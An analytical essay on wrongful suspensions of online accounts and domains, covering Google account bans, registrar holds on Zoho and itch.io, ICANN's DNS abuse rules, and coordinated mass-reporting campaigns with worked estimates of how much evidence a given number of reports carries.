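The cost rule for doubtful flags supports this if the operator applies it to each service separately. Blocking photo uploads may prevent a lot of harm while doing little harm to an innocent user. Cutting off a phone number harms an innocent user much more and does little more to stop someone from sharing images online. The operator would miss that difference if it compared the total possible harm from the user with the harm of closing the whole account.

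### Should suspicion about one photo close a mailbox?

A reviewer may have good reason to suspect that one backed-up photo shows abuse but not know who took it or why. The argument for closing the user's email as well is serious, because an abuser could use it to send the photo, contact a victim or warn an accomplice. The photo may also be the only visible sign of much worse abuse, as in Google's example of a single file that led to the rescue of three children.

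Most of this argument concerns what the user can send. Google could block outgoing messages, uploads and sharing while still letting the user receive mail and security codes. It could also keep a copy of the account for the police so that the user couldn't destroy evidence. An accomplice could still send the user more images, but Google could hold back attachments. The user would keep access to banks, employers and doctors, and the police would have a way to reach the user.

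Well-founded suspicion about one photo justifies locking it and blocking the ways to share it, but usually not closing the user's whole mailbox. Closing the mailbox can be justified if the user sent the image by email or if other evidence points to abuse. Google could reasonably have blocked Cassio's access to the chat service while it checked, because he had used it to send the photos, but it didn't need to cut off the email address he was using to buy a house.

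Returning a suspended user's files is harder. Jason Scott, a digital archivist quoted in Hill's December article, argued that companies should have to give users their data even after closing an account for a violation. A reader of Michael Tsai's blog objected that this would be illegal if the data included abuse material. Google could leave out the files it had flagged, but it might miss other illegal files. Read-only access to ordinary email and contacts would at least avoid returning the user's photo collection.

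Google's current policy allows narrower penalties. Google says it reviews the surrounding content and other factors and may show a warning, restrict particular products or disable the whole account, depending on the severity of the violation. It also says users can have an appeal reviewed up to two times. But Google doesn't explain in the policy which cases lead to which penalty, so a parent can't tell whether a medical photo would now bring a warning or the loss of the whole account.

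### The mistaken suspension of November 2026

A suspension can be broad even when the accusation is not grave. On 28 November 2026, the developer Noah Dunnagan posted that Google had banned his account. According to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*, he lost access to Gmail, Google Photos and Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. Google notified him that a computer program or bot might have created the account.

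Many developers concluded that they could lose their email by using Google's AI tools. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Dunnagan said the ban came while he was completing an identity check that Antigravity required. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had produced a false positive unrelated to AI use. Dunnagan later agreed that Antigravity wasn't the cause. According to ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026), he thought he had triggered the fraud detection by activating a gifted trial on an account he had rarely used.

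A broad lock makes more sense for suspected hijacking than for a suspicious photo. A thief who controls an account can read the owner's email and use it to reset passwords elsewhere, so leaving the mailbox open could do the most damage. A mistaken lock is also easier to correct, because the owner can prove who they are without explaining an image. Google restored Dunnagan's account within a day, though Sharma points out that Dunnagan had a viral post and could directly contact an employee at Google's AI lab, DeepMind.

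Google said it would let more users unlock their accounts with a code sent by text message. This should help with many hijacking errors, but it wouldn't help someone like Mark, whose phone number stopped working along with his account. A thief who had taken over the number could also pass the check.

In a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?*, Google said its standard approach to users who break the rules of Antigravity or its Gemini AI models is to warn them first, then disable only the service involved and leave the rest of the account working. TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* reports that Google engineer Varun Mohan then announced a change to Antigravity's terms to limit suspensions to that app. If this was already the standard approach, the earlier terms may have allowed broader suspensions.

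The limit is sensible, but it covers only violations of the AI services' own rules. A false alarm about hijacking can still lock the whole account, as it did for Dunnagan. Problems can also spread between services without a full suspension. Another developer, Ed Andersen, said trying to buy fried chicken with his phone had led Google to freeze his payments account, which stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators.

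It is less clear what happens when use of an AI service also raises child safety concerns. Android Authority reported one family's claim that Google banned a teenager over explicit use of its Gemini chatbot, then banned every account connected to the same tablet, including the parents' and siblings'. Google had not confirmed this when the article appeared. If the family is right, Google suspended people whose only connection to the alleged violation was a shared device.

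## Domain suspensions triggered by abuse reports

Suspending a domain name immediately cuts off everyone who relies on it, including people who have never heard of the company that suspended it, whereas suspending a Google account mainly harms its user. In 2018 a registrar took an email provider with about 30 million users offline after complaints about phishing. In 2024 an online games shop went offline for several hours over a single fan page that its founder says he had already deleted.

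### What a hold switches off

A registry publishes the zone, a list of the servers that hold the technical records for each domain name with the registry's ending. When a registrant, the registrar's customer, switches a name to different servers, the registrar passes the change on to the registry.

When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. The registry's servers point to the servers that hold the domain's records, which give the website's numeric address and the name of the machine that accepts the domain's mail. A hold removes the domain's entry from the registry's zone, so every lookup that depends on it fails, whether for the website, its mail or a subdomain.

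A website's servers keep running while its domain is suspended. During the 2024 outage, people could still open the games shop by typing its numeric address, according to Techdirt's *IP Slapstick*, though few visitors would know that address. Lifting the hold doesn't reconnect everyone immediately, because the servers that look up domain names for users keep copies of recent answers for a while.

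A registrar can't remove a single page from a website. It can pass a complaint about a page to the site's owner or host, but if they do nothing, it has to either leave the page up or suspend the whole domain. Suspension also stops email at that domain, so an owner who uses an address there can't receive the registrar's reply to an appeal.

### Zoho and the phishing complaints

Zoho sells email and office software to businesses. On 24 September 2018 its registrar, TierraNet, took down zoho.com after complaints that people were using Zoho's email service for phishing. Sophos News' *Domain flub leaves 30 million customers high and dry* (2018) describes how Zoho's chief executive, Sridhar Vembu, couldn't reach TierraNet's senior managers and asked strangers on Twitter to help. Zoho couldn't use its own domain to tell customers what had happened.

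The two companies disagreed about what led to the suspension. iTnews' *SaaS provider Zoho disappears after domain rego is pulled* reports that a TierraNet representative told a customer Zoho had ignored repeated requests to act against phishing emails. Vembu replied that Zoho had received only three complaints in two months, had acted on two immediately and was still investigating the third. He said an automated script had shut down the domain without warning or checking the domain's traffic. TierraNet did not answer him on social media, and it remains unclear whether a person approved the decision.

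If TierraNet did use a report threshold, three complaints was very low for a company of Zoho's size. If one in 100,000 of Zoho's 30 million users sent phishing emails, there would be 300 offenders, and Zoho would keep receiving complaints even if it removed them quickly. Every large email provider will eventually reach a fixed threshold that ignores the number of users. Such a threshold may also miss a criminal with a new domain whose first victims haven't complained yet.

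After the outage, the email security firm Cofense found that 40% of the keyloggers it analysed (malware that records what a victim types) used Zoho to send out the stolen data, according to Webhosting.info. This was a share of Cofense's malware samples, not of Zoho's users, but it suggests that three complaints greatly understated the problem. It is also a good reason for a registrar to press Zoho to close abusive accounts faster. Zoho could close those accounts one at a time, whereas TierraNet could only stop them by cutting off everyone else as well.

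TierraNet's representative estimated that service would return in 24 to 48 hours. Zoho moved the domain to Cloudflare and was back online sooner, although some customers still couldn't connect because of the stored DNS answers. Vembu explained to them how to change their DNS settings. He then announced that Zoho would become a registrar itself, which most businesses are far too small to do, so that other companies' algorithms could not take it offline.

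### Itch.io and the fan page

Itch.io is a shop where independent developers sell games. In early December 2024 it received complaints about a page that a user had made for *Funko Fusion*, a video game based on the toy company Funko's collectible figures. The complaints came from BrandShield, a firm whose software searches the internet for misuse of its clients' brands. BrandShield had reported the page for "fraud and phishing" separately to itch.io's host, Linode, and its registrar, iwantmyname.

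Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024) reproduces a post in which the site's founder, Leaf Corcoran, gave his account. He thought the complaints were unjustified, but he removed the page, disabled the user's account and told both companies. Linode closed its case, but iwantmyname never replied. Five or six days after the reports arrived, he got an alert that the site was down and found that the domain was on hold. He wrote to the registrar's abuse and support addresses, got no answer, and complained publicly. The site was working again by 7 am Eastern time on Monday 9 December.

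All four parties commented, and each described the events differently.

| Who | On the page | On the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Corcoran | A fan page with screenshots and links to the official site | The registrar ignored his message that the page was gone |
| BrandShield | Infringing content, which its AI had correctly identified | It had asked for the removal of one web address, and the service providers chose to take down the domain |
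| Funko | An imitation of the *Funko Fusion* development website | It had not asked for the removal of the whole platform |
| iwantmyname | An issue that the registrant needed to resolve | It restored the domain after the registrant "finally responded" |

BrandShield and Funko are probably right that nobody asked for the whole site to be taken down. But BrandShield sent its request to the registrar, iwantmyname, which could not remove a single page. BrandShield had already reported the page to the host, Linode, and itch.io was willing to delete it. The report to iwantmyname therefore added little except the risk of a domain hold, at least until Linode and itch.io had had time to respond.

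The phishing label is harder to defend. In the statements that the press quoted, neither BrandShield nor Funko claimed that the page collected passwords or money. BrandShield told the technology site Gizmodo that its AI had correctly identified infringing content (*Indie Game Platform Itch.io Says Its Domain Was Nuked*), which would be a reason to complain about intellectual property, not phishing. Corcoran suspects that BrandShield chose the more serious label to get a faster response. The software may instead have mistaken a page full of official screenshots for a fake version of the game's website. The public statements don't show which explanation is correct.

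Know Your Meme quotes the registrar's statement to the games site Polygon that Corcoran "finally responded." This seems to contradict his account, but they could both be true if the registrar had received his earlier message and not read it. Linode's decision to close its case supports his claim that he had removed the page, though it isn't evidence of what iwantmyname received. PC Gamer's *Indie games site Itch.io temporarily taken down by Funko* quotes Itch.io's guess that an automated system disabled the domain because nobody had read the reply. If so, a staff member could have prevented the outage by opening the reported page and seeing that it no longer existed.

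It is unclear whether the registry or the registrar imposed the hold. Corcoran saw the code serverHold, which normally means the registry acted, but he saw it on the registrar's control panel. Either way, itch.io and the developers who sell there lost hours of possible sales.

### When one company's blocklist becomes another's verdict

Registries also suspend domains because another company has listed them as dangerous. One of the most influential lists is Google Safe Browsing, which the major browsers use to show a full-screen warning before a visitor opens a listed site. According to *Abuse investigation by registries*, a help page from the registrar Openprovider, registries usually report the suspicious names they find, but some suspend them without telling the registrar.

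Radix, the registry for .online, .site and several other endings, told the owner of one .online domain that it had suspended the domain because of a Google Safe Browsing listing. Radix would consider lifting the suspension only after the owner got Google to remove the listing. On NamePros, a forum for people who buy and sell domains, ryan87 pointed out that owners must prove control of a domain in Google Search Console before they can request a review, and that this check works only if the domain resolves. The suspension had stopped the domain from resolving, so the owner couldn't request the review needed to get the listing removed.

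The owner got out of this loop through publicity. According to an update quoted in Feedbagel's *The Risks of Using .online Domains*, Google removed the listing within 40 minutes of the owner's post appearing on Hacker News, a popular technology forum. The owner then had to ask Radix to lift its hold. Openprovider's help page mentions a form for contesting Radix suspensions, including false positives, but the message to this owner suggests that the form would not have helped while the listing remained.

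Even with a workable appeal, the same list may not be suitable for both browser warnings and domain holds. A visitor can click past a warning, whereas a hold disables the website and its email for everyone. Suppose missing a phishing site does nine times as much harm as wrongly putting a warning on an innocent one. To minimize expected harm, Google should show the warning when the probability of phishing is above 10%. If a hold does ten times as much harm to an innocent owner as a warning, the registry should wait until the probability is above about 53%. The threshold for a hold should be higher still, because the browser warning already protects many visitors and the hold therefore prevents less additional harm.

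A registry that copies a listing may also know very little about the evidence behind it. Two companies then appear to agree that a site is dangerous when only one has checked. The listing can be much broader than the problem, too. Google listed an entire 25-year-old family domain because of a false positive on one subdomain, according to ryan87, the domain's owner. In *Google Safe Browsing Incident*, ericselin, the founder of the web host statichost.eu, complained that Google had wrongly flagged the host's entire domain for about six hours in September 2025. If a registry had suspended the domain during those hours, every site on it could have stayed offline long after Google corrected the listing.

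A better appeals process makes such mistakes less harmful. The .xyz registry automatically suspends domains that appear on blocklists. One suspended domain belonged to the man who writes Domain Name Wire, a news site about the domain business. Nobody had told him, and he found out only when he logged in to his registrar, Namecheap. He filled in the registry's form and had the domain back within two days. It had only displayed a "for sale" page, so the outage probably cost him little.

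The registry's chief executive, Daniel Negari, replied that its contracts forbid it to contact registrants directly. It sends registrars a daily list of suspensions and relies on them to tell the owners. He also argued that owners often first learn from a suspension that criminals have broken into their servers, and that many are relieved. This is a fair defence of suspending a domain before its owner knows about the problem, but only if the owner hears about the suspension soon afterwards.

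### The duty to act, and the advice not to overreact

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars to act promptly when they have "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain for DNS abuse. ICANN defines DNS abuse as phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to fraudulent sites) and spam that delivers any of these. Trademark and copyright infringement are not on the list, so whether a registrar has to act on a complaint can depend on how the complaint is labeled.

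These contracts cover generic endings such as .com and .online but not country-code endings such as .io, so the new duty did not apply to itch.io's domain. However, a registrar may well use the same abuse process for all the domains it sells.

Evidence is actionable if the information readily available to the registrar is enough to reasonably conclude that abuse is taking place. Even when a complaint is vague, ICANN expects the registrar to investigate using information it can reasonably access, such as the customer's account history and the reported page. Automatically suspending a domain because a complaint went unanswered, without anyone looking at the page, would be hard to reconcile with this expectation.

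ICANN sets no deadline. In its examples, registrars act within two or three business days, but it says these times are only illustrations and that more dangerous cases may need a faster response. The registrar must also consider collateral damage, meaning harm to the domain's other users. For this reason, the car dealership chain in ICANN's example kept its domain. If this rule had existed in 2018, it would have favoured pressing Zoho to close the phishing accounts over suspending zoho.com.

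Registries have a similar duty, but a registry that finds a domain on Google's list can fulfil it by sending the evidence to the registrar instead of immediately suspending the domain itself. The registrar can then ask the owner about the problem while the domain still works, which would also avoid the loop that trapped the .online owner.

Telling a criminal's domain from a legitimate one can require judgement. At a June 2026 meeting recorded in ICANN's *DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1 (2 of 4)* (2026), Volker Greimann, speaking from a registrar's perspective, noted that criminals often abuse a legitimate service or a subdomain rather than the domain itself. Another participant, Reg Levy, said the registrar decides by "gut feel". She contrasted a name like facebook-exploit-com.cloud with a domain that seemed legitimate when bought but caused trouble six years later. Anyone who spent a minute looking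 at Zoho or itch.io would have recognised a legitimate business.

ICANN's rules help the person who reports abuse more than the domain owner who responds. A registrar must confirm that it has received an abuse report, in enough detail for the reporter to prove they sent it. ICANN's advisory mentions no similar confirmation for the owner's reply, and receipt of that reply was the point in dispute at itch.io. ICANN can suspend or end a registrar's contract for failing to deal with abuse, but the advisory includes no appeal for an owner whose domain a registrar has wrongly suspended. In ICANN's investigations, collateral damage comes up mainly when registrars explain why they didn't do more.

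### Phishing sites that stay up

Many people who fight online fraud have the opposite complaint, that registrars leave dangerous sites running. If a phishing page deceives 20 people a day, taking it down after two days instead of three weeks protects 380 people.

PhishDestroy (2026), a group that reports phishing sites, says it sent the registrar NameSilo more than 20 reports between 2023 and 2026 about a site it accuses of stealing an estimated $10–20 million, and that NameSilo took no action. It says three other registrars reviewed the same evidence and suspended the domain within days. NameSilo denied receiving any reports and called the site's operator the victim. If PhishDestroy describes the other registrars' decisions correctly, they are the more persuasive part of its account, because they show that other companies found the evidence sufficient.

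Some registrars seem to have a much larger problem. According to MonstaDomains' *Real Domain Registrar DNS Abuse You Must Protect Against*, ICANN issued a formal breach notice to the Bulgarian registrar MainReg in January 2026, stating that people had reported about 45% of its domains for phishing. Reports aren't proof, and the figure doesn't show how long each site stayed up, but it's hard to explain such a large share by false complaints alone. Such a registrar should probably suspend far more domains than it does.

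Measuring delay properly requires data from many registrars on the time between a phishing site's discovery and its removal. ICANN's board has acknowledged that ICANN's enforcement staff see only the cases that reach them. The board has pointed to NetBeacon, an institute that works against DNS abuse, which tracks the median time to mitigation and separates domains that criminals registered from those they broke into. This distinction matters because a fast suspension does much less collateral damage when the domain belongs to the criminals.

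Slow responses and wrongful suspensions can also both result from unread messages. A report about a real phishing site has no effect if nobody reads the abuse inbox. If the registrar's software suspends a domain whenever a case stays open too long, an innocent site can go down because nobody read its owner's reply. Shortening the automatic deadline would reduce the delay but cause more outages like itch.io's. Hiring enough people to read the messages would help with both problems, though it would cost more.

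### Appeals remain unfinished business

ICANN's policy work in 2026 mainly concerns the complaint that registrars do too little about abuse. A working group is drafting a rule on "associated domain checks". Once a registrar has actionable evidence that a customer's domain is abusive, it would have to investigate other domains linked to that customer. This makes sense against criminals who register names in bulk, because removing one name at a time barely slows them down. The draft excludes hijacked domains, but a mistake about one domain could still bring a customer's other domains under suspicion, so the rule would make a way to correct mistakes more important.

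NetBeacon had proposed such a remedy in May 2025, in a paper that also recommended the checks. GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a June 2026 briefing for the committee through which governments advise ICANN, describes the proposal as a way for registrants to challenge mistaken actions by registrars or registries. Commenters in a public consultation named a "Recourse Mechanism" as another priority, according to a November summary by ICANN (2025). The Business Constituency (2026), which represents business users within ICANN, supported deadlines for registrars but also wanted recourse for registrants.

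The working group's charter includes the question of what remedies registrants should have if the checks harm them. By May 2026, the group had provisionally answered that existing procedures, contracts and laws already provide some safeguards, but it had not yet assessed the impact. At the June meeting, the group's chair, Paul McGrady, listed recourse mechanisms among the out-of-scope ideas that would go back to the council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the ICANN body that develops policy for generic domains.

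The GNSO (2026) published the group's initial report on 18 August, with eight preliminary recommendations on the checks, and opened a 40-day public comment period, according to CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*. An April timeline in ICANN At-Large's *At-Large Workspace on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1* put the final report in September 2027. A common right of appeal would probably need a separate policy process after the council takes up the idea. Until then, an owner's chances depend largely on the registry and registrar involved, which can differ as much as .xyz, with its two-day form, and .online, with its loop.

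## Mass reporting: many complaints against one target

In mass reporting, people coordinate to file many abuse reports against one target to have it removed. The complaints that preceded Zoho's outage seem to have concerned real phishing emails. But people who want to silence someone can send hundreds of complaints about an account that has broken no rules. Software that only counts reports would rate that account as far more suspicious than Zoho.

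### How it differs from honest reporting

In a mass reporting campaign, somebody chooses a target and others follow by reporting it. The operator sees a sudden pile of complaints about one account, much as it might when a popular account posts a threat and thousands of strangers independently report it within an hour.

Meta uses a narrower definition of mass reporting. *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that the company began developing in early 2021. It forbids networks from coordinating reports to get accounts or posts "incorrectly taken down", and it can apply to people using their real names as well as to fake accounts. Because of the word "incorrectly", Meta has to decide whether the target broke a rule before it can decide whether the campaign violated the policy.

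Campaigns whose members sincerely believe the target is guilty are a good test of both definitions. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) cites two studies of fans who reported posts to protect someone they admired. Taylor Swift's fans reported pornographic deepfakes of her on X, and fans of Chinese celebrities organised reports against critical posts on Weibo. Both groups may well have thought they were doing the right thing, but sexual deepfakes of a real person break most platforms' rules, while criticising a celebrity usually doesn't. Only the Weibo fans engaged in mass reporting under Meta's definition, although Swift's fans also did under the broader one if they coordinated their reports.

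The broader definition works better as a warning about counting reports than as an accusation, which would be unfair to Swift's fans because they were right. A thousand fans who answer the same appeal haven't made a thousand separate judgements, even if the appeal is justified. The number of coordinated reports therefore means little, and the operator can only tell from the reported material whether the target broke a rule. The participants' sincerity doesn't change this, though it does matter when the operator decides whether to punish them.

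### What a count of reports proves

Suppose that for every account that breaks a rule there are 1,000 that don't, so the odds that a given account is guilty are 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that a user is five times as likely to report a guilty account as an innocent one. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 5. Call this ratio r and the number of independent reports n:

odds after n reports = prior odds × r^n

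Four reports raise the odds to 625 to 1,000, a probability of 625 / 1,625, or about 38%. A fifth raises the probability to 76%. If missing a violation is nine times as bad as a wrongful suspension, the threshold for acting is 10%, and three independent reports (11%) would be just enough.

Now suppose one person controls all four accounts. If he reports the target from one, he will report it from the others whether or not it is guilty, so the extra reports add no information. The four reports count as one, the odds are 5 to 1,000, and the probability is about 0.5%. An operator who treated the reports as independent would overestimate the chance of guilt by a factor of 77.

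Even 0.5% is too high if the person reporting picks targets for their politics. He would then be as likely to report an innocent critic as a guilty one, so r would be 1 and his report wouldn't change the odds.

Abuse reports vary a lot in quality. Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015), in *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, studied 10 million abuse reports that users of Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site, filed in 2012 and 2013. Users could file unlimited reports and faced no penalty for wrong ones, but human inspectors checked the reported posts before deleting anything. The correlation between the number of reports each user filed and the number inspectors upheld was 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers. The researchers concluded that a reported post very probably broke the rules.

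The correlation doesn't prove that most reports were valid, though they may well have been. If inspectors had upheld exactly one in ten of each user's reports, the correlation would have been perfect even though 90% of the reports were wrong. The high figures do suggest that few users filed large numbers of reports that inspectors then rejected, as a mass reporter would if inspectors judged reports correctly. A campaign against a few hundred people could still have gone unnoticed among 10 million reports.

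Reports can be much less reliable when the form attracts hostile attention. In November 2014, Twitter let Women, Action, and the Media, a North American non-profit, collect harassment reports and pass on the serious ones. Matias, Johnson and colleagues (2015) found in *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* that the group received 811 reports in three weeks, treated 317 (39%) as genuine and escalated 161. Twitter acted on 55% of the escalated cases. Some of the other 494 reports were malicious, filed by people who wanted to silence an account or who pretended to be victims to waste the reviewers' time. These people had probably learned of the project through news coverage, which reached 21 countries.

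### Weighting reporters by their record

Some people report more accurately than others, so an operator can give each reporter a separate value of r based on how often its staff upheld that person's earlier reports. Someone with an excellent record might get 50, and someone who reports indiscriminately would get 1. In the worked example, two reports from people with an r of 50 would raise the probability of a violation from 0.1% to 71%, while a hundred reports from people with an r of 1 would leave it unchanged.

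The weight of a brand-new account is harder to choose. At a weight of 1.2, a single report barely changes the odds of a violation, but 50 reports multiply the odds by about 9,100 if the system treats them as independent, and the probability of a violation reaches 90%. An attacker can create 50 accounts to do this. The operator therefore has to give unknown accounts a weight of 1 or identify which reports belong together and count each group once.

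Similar wording across reports can reveal coordination. Laufer and Grupen (2022), in *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing*, analysed 5,164 call logs from VOICE, a US hotline about crimes by immigrants that opponents had flooded with false reports. The researchers measured how similar the logs were by converting each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The false reports covered a wider range of subjects, including UFOs, than the real ones, but their wording within each subject was fairly similar, which suggests that many callers were taking part in the same campaigns.

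These callers wanted to disable the hotline and made little effort to sound credible. Someone who wants an activist's account suspended would be more careful, and Laufer and Grupen warned that a language model can word every complaint differently. Many report forms ask for little more than a category, so there may be no wording to compare. An operator can instead look for groups of accounts that repeatedly report the same unrelated targets. Strangers who honestly report the same threat may all do so within an hour, but they're unlikely to report someone else together the next day.

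Weighting makes low-effort attacks useless, but it has a more serious weakness, which is that it makes patient attacks much stronger. An attacker can report obvious spam for months, earn a weight of 50 on each of four accounts, and then use all four to report one person. If the system doesn't detect that he owns all four, it will put the probability of a violation above 99.9%, compared with 38% if it had given everyone a weight of 5.

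Keeping a separate record of each reporter's accuracy for each kind of violation would help, because someone who is good at recognising spam may not be good at judging hate speech. It would also make an attacker's preparation slower and riskier. But if staff wrongly uphold a false report, the attacker's record improves and his next report counts for more. It is therefore safer for a trusted reporter's complaint to speed up review than to trigger an automatic suspension.

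### Inside a reporting campaign

On 31 August 2020, Facebook (now Meta) removed a network that it traced to people in Pakistan. Three days earlier, it had given part of the network's data to the Stanford Internet Observatory. *Reporting for Duty* (Grossman, Ewald et al., 2020) examined 54 Pages, 66 Groups, 283 profiles and 96 Instagram accounts from the network, but 43 of the Groups were private, which limited what the researchers could see.

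The network had been organising reports since May 2020 against people it considered hostile to Islam or to Pakistan's government and army, and against Ahmadis, a religious minority. Leaders appear to have agreed on targets in small private Groups, one with only three members. They then passed the names to larger Groups, with links straight to Facebook's report form, so hundreds of reports might reflect the judgement of three people. A single post could list up to 80 profiles. Some members used a browser extension that filed the reports for them. Group rules required members to report only from fake accounts and to keep at least two each.

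Grossman and colleagues found no sign that ordinary members received anything for their work. The members seem to have acted out of patriotism and religious duty, so the campaign was at least partly sincere. But they could believe that someone was an enemy of Islam without believing that he had broken Facebook's rules. The network often accused its targets of hate speech or of using a fake account, regardless of what had actually angered its members. Some of these accusations were still correct, because a number of the targets used deliberately insulting fake names, which Facebook forbids.

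The network boasted of more than 200 successes. Grossman and colleagues identified 208 reported profiles that were no longer online but couldn't determine whether the reports were the cause. A member had also reported the well-known human rights activist Mohammad Jibran Nasir and an Ahmadi association, but both were still on Facebook. The 208 are hard to interpret without the total number of targets. If the network had reported 250 accounts, it would have been extremely effective, but if it had reported 20,000, only about 1% had disappeared, which might have happened anyway.

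### Vietnam and the networks Meta removed later

Vietnamese activists had complained of the same tactic for years. ARTICLE 19's *Vietnam*, a 2014 statement by free-expression groups, said that the users of at least 100 accounts had lost access to Facebook since the end of June. Vietnamese users blamed commentators working for the government, who had flooded the company with abuse reports.

The Intercept (2020) later gained access to E47, a closed Facebook group in which government supporters chose accounts to report. Facebook removed the group in July 2021, after Reuters asked about it. According to Cyprus Mail (2021), which carried the Reuters story, E47 had mobilised soldiers and civilians and had links to Force 47, the Vietnamese military's online unit. Many other Force 47 accounts stayed up. A company source said this was because their owners used their real names and so broke no rule.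 Since the policy also covers authentic accounts that coordinate false reports, Facebook presumably had no evidence that these accounts had done so.

In December 2021, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) announced the removal of a Vietnamese network that had sent hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against critics of the government. The network relied mainly on authentic accounts and duplicates of them. According to a passage of Meta's full report that Hack Liberty reproduces, some members also renamed fake accounts to resemble a target, and the network's most common complaints included impersonation. This comes close to planting evidence, because a reviewer who checks the complaint will find a matching account. The tactic could therefore work even if the number of reports had no effect on the reviewer's decision.

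According to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*, the Vietnamese government claimed that the accounts Meta removed belonged to "anti-state" elements, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's description of the people those accounts attacked. The removals don't seem to have solved the problem. Global Voices' *How Vietnam’s state trolls are undermining free speech and democracy* (2023) describes how the opposition group Viet Tan's page was frequently suspended after mass reporting. In Keeton-Olsen's *The Vietnamese military has a troll army and Facebook is its weapon* (2023), activists said the harassment had never stopped and that it reached people writing in Vietnamese from other countries.

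Meta found similar campaigns elsewhere. In early 2022, it said it had removed a network in Russia that reported people for "fictitious policy violations" (Meta, 2022). The members organised their reports in a Facebook group of around 50 people that was supposedly about cooking, according to Euronews (2022). DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) says they used both fake and authentic accounts to send thousands of complaints. A network in Indonesia replaced letters with numbers in posts about its targets to make the posts harder to detect. Like the Vietnamese network, it sometimes set up fake accounts in real people's names, then used them to report those people for impersonation.

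| Network | What the company removed | Whom it reported | Typical accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, August 2020 | 741 accounts, Groups and Pages | Critics of Islam, the government and the army, and Ahmadis | Hate speech, fake account |
| Vietnam, late 2021 | A network whose size Gleicher did not give | Critics of the government | Impersonation |
| Russia, early 2022 | About 200 accounts | People mostly in Ukraine and Russia | Hate speech, bullying |
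| Indonesia, April to June 2022 | About 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages | Mainly people in the Wahhabi Muslim community | Hate speech, impersonation, terrorism, bullying |

A network's size is a poor guide to how much harm it did. The Pakistani total includes fan pages for the Indian army whose purpose the Stanford researchers couldn't work out, and about 200 accounts were enough for thousands of complaints in Russia. Neither Gleicher nor Nimmo and colleagues say how many complaints led Meta to remove something, which would show whether the campaigns worked. Meta is in the best position to know, but it has an obvious reason not to publicize its mistakes.

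### Suspending accounts for money

Some people mass-report for profit. *The Insta-mafia*, Kayser-Bril's investigation for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes a few dozen teenagers, mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, who got Instagram users suspended and boasted about it. One person with several accounts and a simple script could report someone hundreds of times. The teenagers usually alleged spam, impersonation or a risk of suicide, misusing an option that Instagram had added in 2016 for users in danger.

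A 16-year-old who called himself Zen said that once an account was suspended, he would write to Facebook, Instagram's owner, and claim that the account was his. Facebook asked for a photo of him holding a handwritten code, in what seemed to be an automated process, and gave him the account. He sold it for $20 to $50, depending on the number of followers. Accounts with a few thousand followers could sell for up to $200 on a resale site.

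If Zen was telling the truth, Facebook's check showed that a real person was asking for the account, but not that he owned it. The suspension made the theft easier because the real owner was locked out and had to make the same claim as the thief. Making appeals simpler for innocent users can therefore help impostors unless the operator checks each claim against something only the owner could have, such as a device that has used the account for years.

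Zen is the main source for the takeover story, but Kayser-Bril has better evidence that the group could get people suspended. He saw the username of a Dutch teenager, whom he calls Emma, in the Telegram group where the attackers met. She had more than 20,000 followers. Two days after AlgorithmWatch spoke to her in November 2020, her account was gone, and it was still unavailable two months later.

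A group in Pakistan sold a $10 licence for software that automated reports on Facebook. The unlicensed version came with a list of targets, which the group updated about twice a month. Kayser-Bril counted about 400 targets in 40 countries, including Ahmadis, atheists, feminists, journalists and LGBTQ+ advocates. The group's customers were paying to join a campaign, whereas the Vietnamese network may have been closer to a service for hire. Its members advertised "abusive services" in their profiles, though Meta didn't specify what they sold.

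### What the targets experience

People who make a living on social media are especially vulnerable to mass reporting because they can't hide from hostile strangers without also hiding from their audience. In *The weaponization of platform governance*, Meisner (2023) interviewed creators who had been mass-reported. He found that the attacks left them with few sources of help, partly because the resulting penalties restricted their access to the platform's support.

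The people Kayser-Bril interviewed had similar trouble. Attackers had reported Emma five or six times in two years, once for impersonating someone else, although her account was full of selfies. She recovered it each time until the last, but had to switch to a business account to reach anyone at Facebook. Trista Hendren, a publisher of feminist books in Norway and one of the Pakistani group's targets, said that official procedures had never helped her in eight years and that only personal contacts at the company got her posts and accounts back. A woman in Berlin quit social media after repeated abuse that included false reports.

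Targets often can't tell whether a group has mass-reported them. An atheist in Belfast, whom Kayser-Bril calls Mahmud, said Facebook had blocked "hundreds" of his posts over seven years. His name was on the Pakistani list, but Facebook doesn't tell users who reported them, so he couldn't know whether the group was responsible. AlgorithmWatch also surveyed 75 Facebook users in Britain, of whom 21 said the platform had blocked or suspended them. The sample wasn't representative, and some of the 21 may have broken the rules.

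These accounts are good evidence of what a successful attack does to someone, but not of how often attacks succeed, because Meisner and Kayser-Bril looked for people who had suffered from them. Targets of failed campaigns may never have noticed them.

### Is volume alone enough?

Kayser-Bril writes that Facebook suspended an account after "several such reports", and many targets also believe that repeated reports lead to suspensions. Facebook declined to answer his detailed questions on the record. It said in a statement that it didn't allow people to abuse its reporting systems and had invested in detecting coordinated and automated reports, but it did not deny that the number of reports matters. Meta later came closer to denying this. It told the Oversight Board what it looks at when someone reports an account, and did not include the number of reports.

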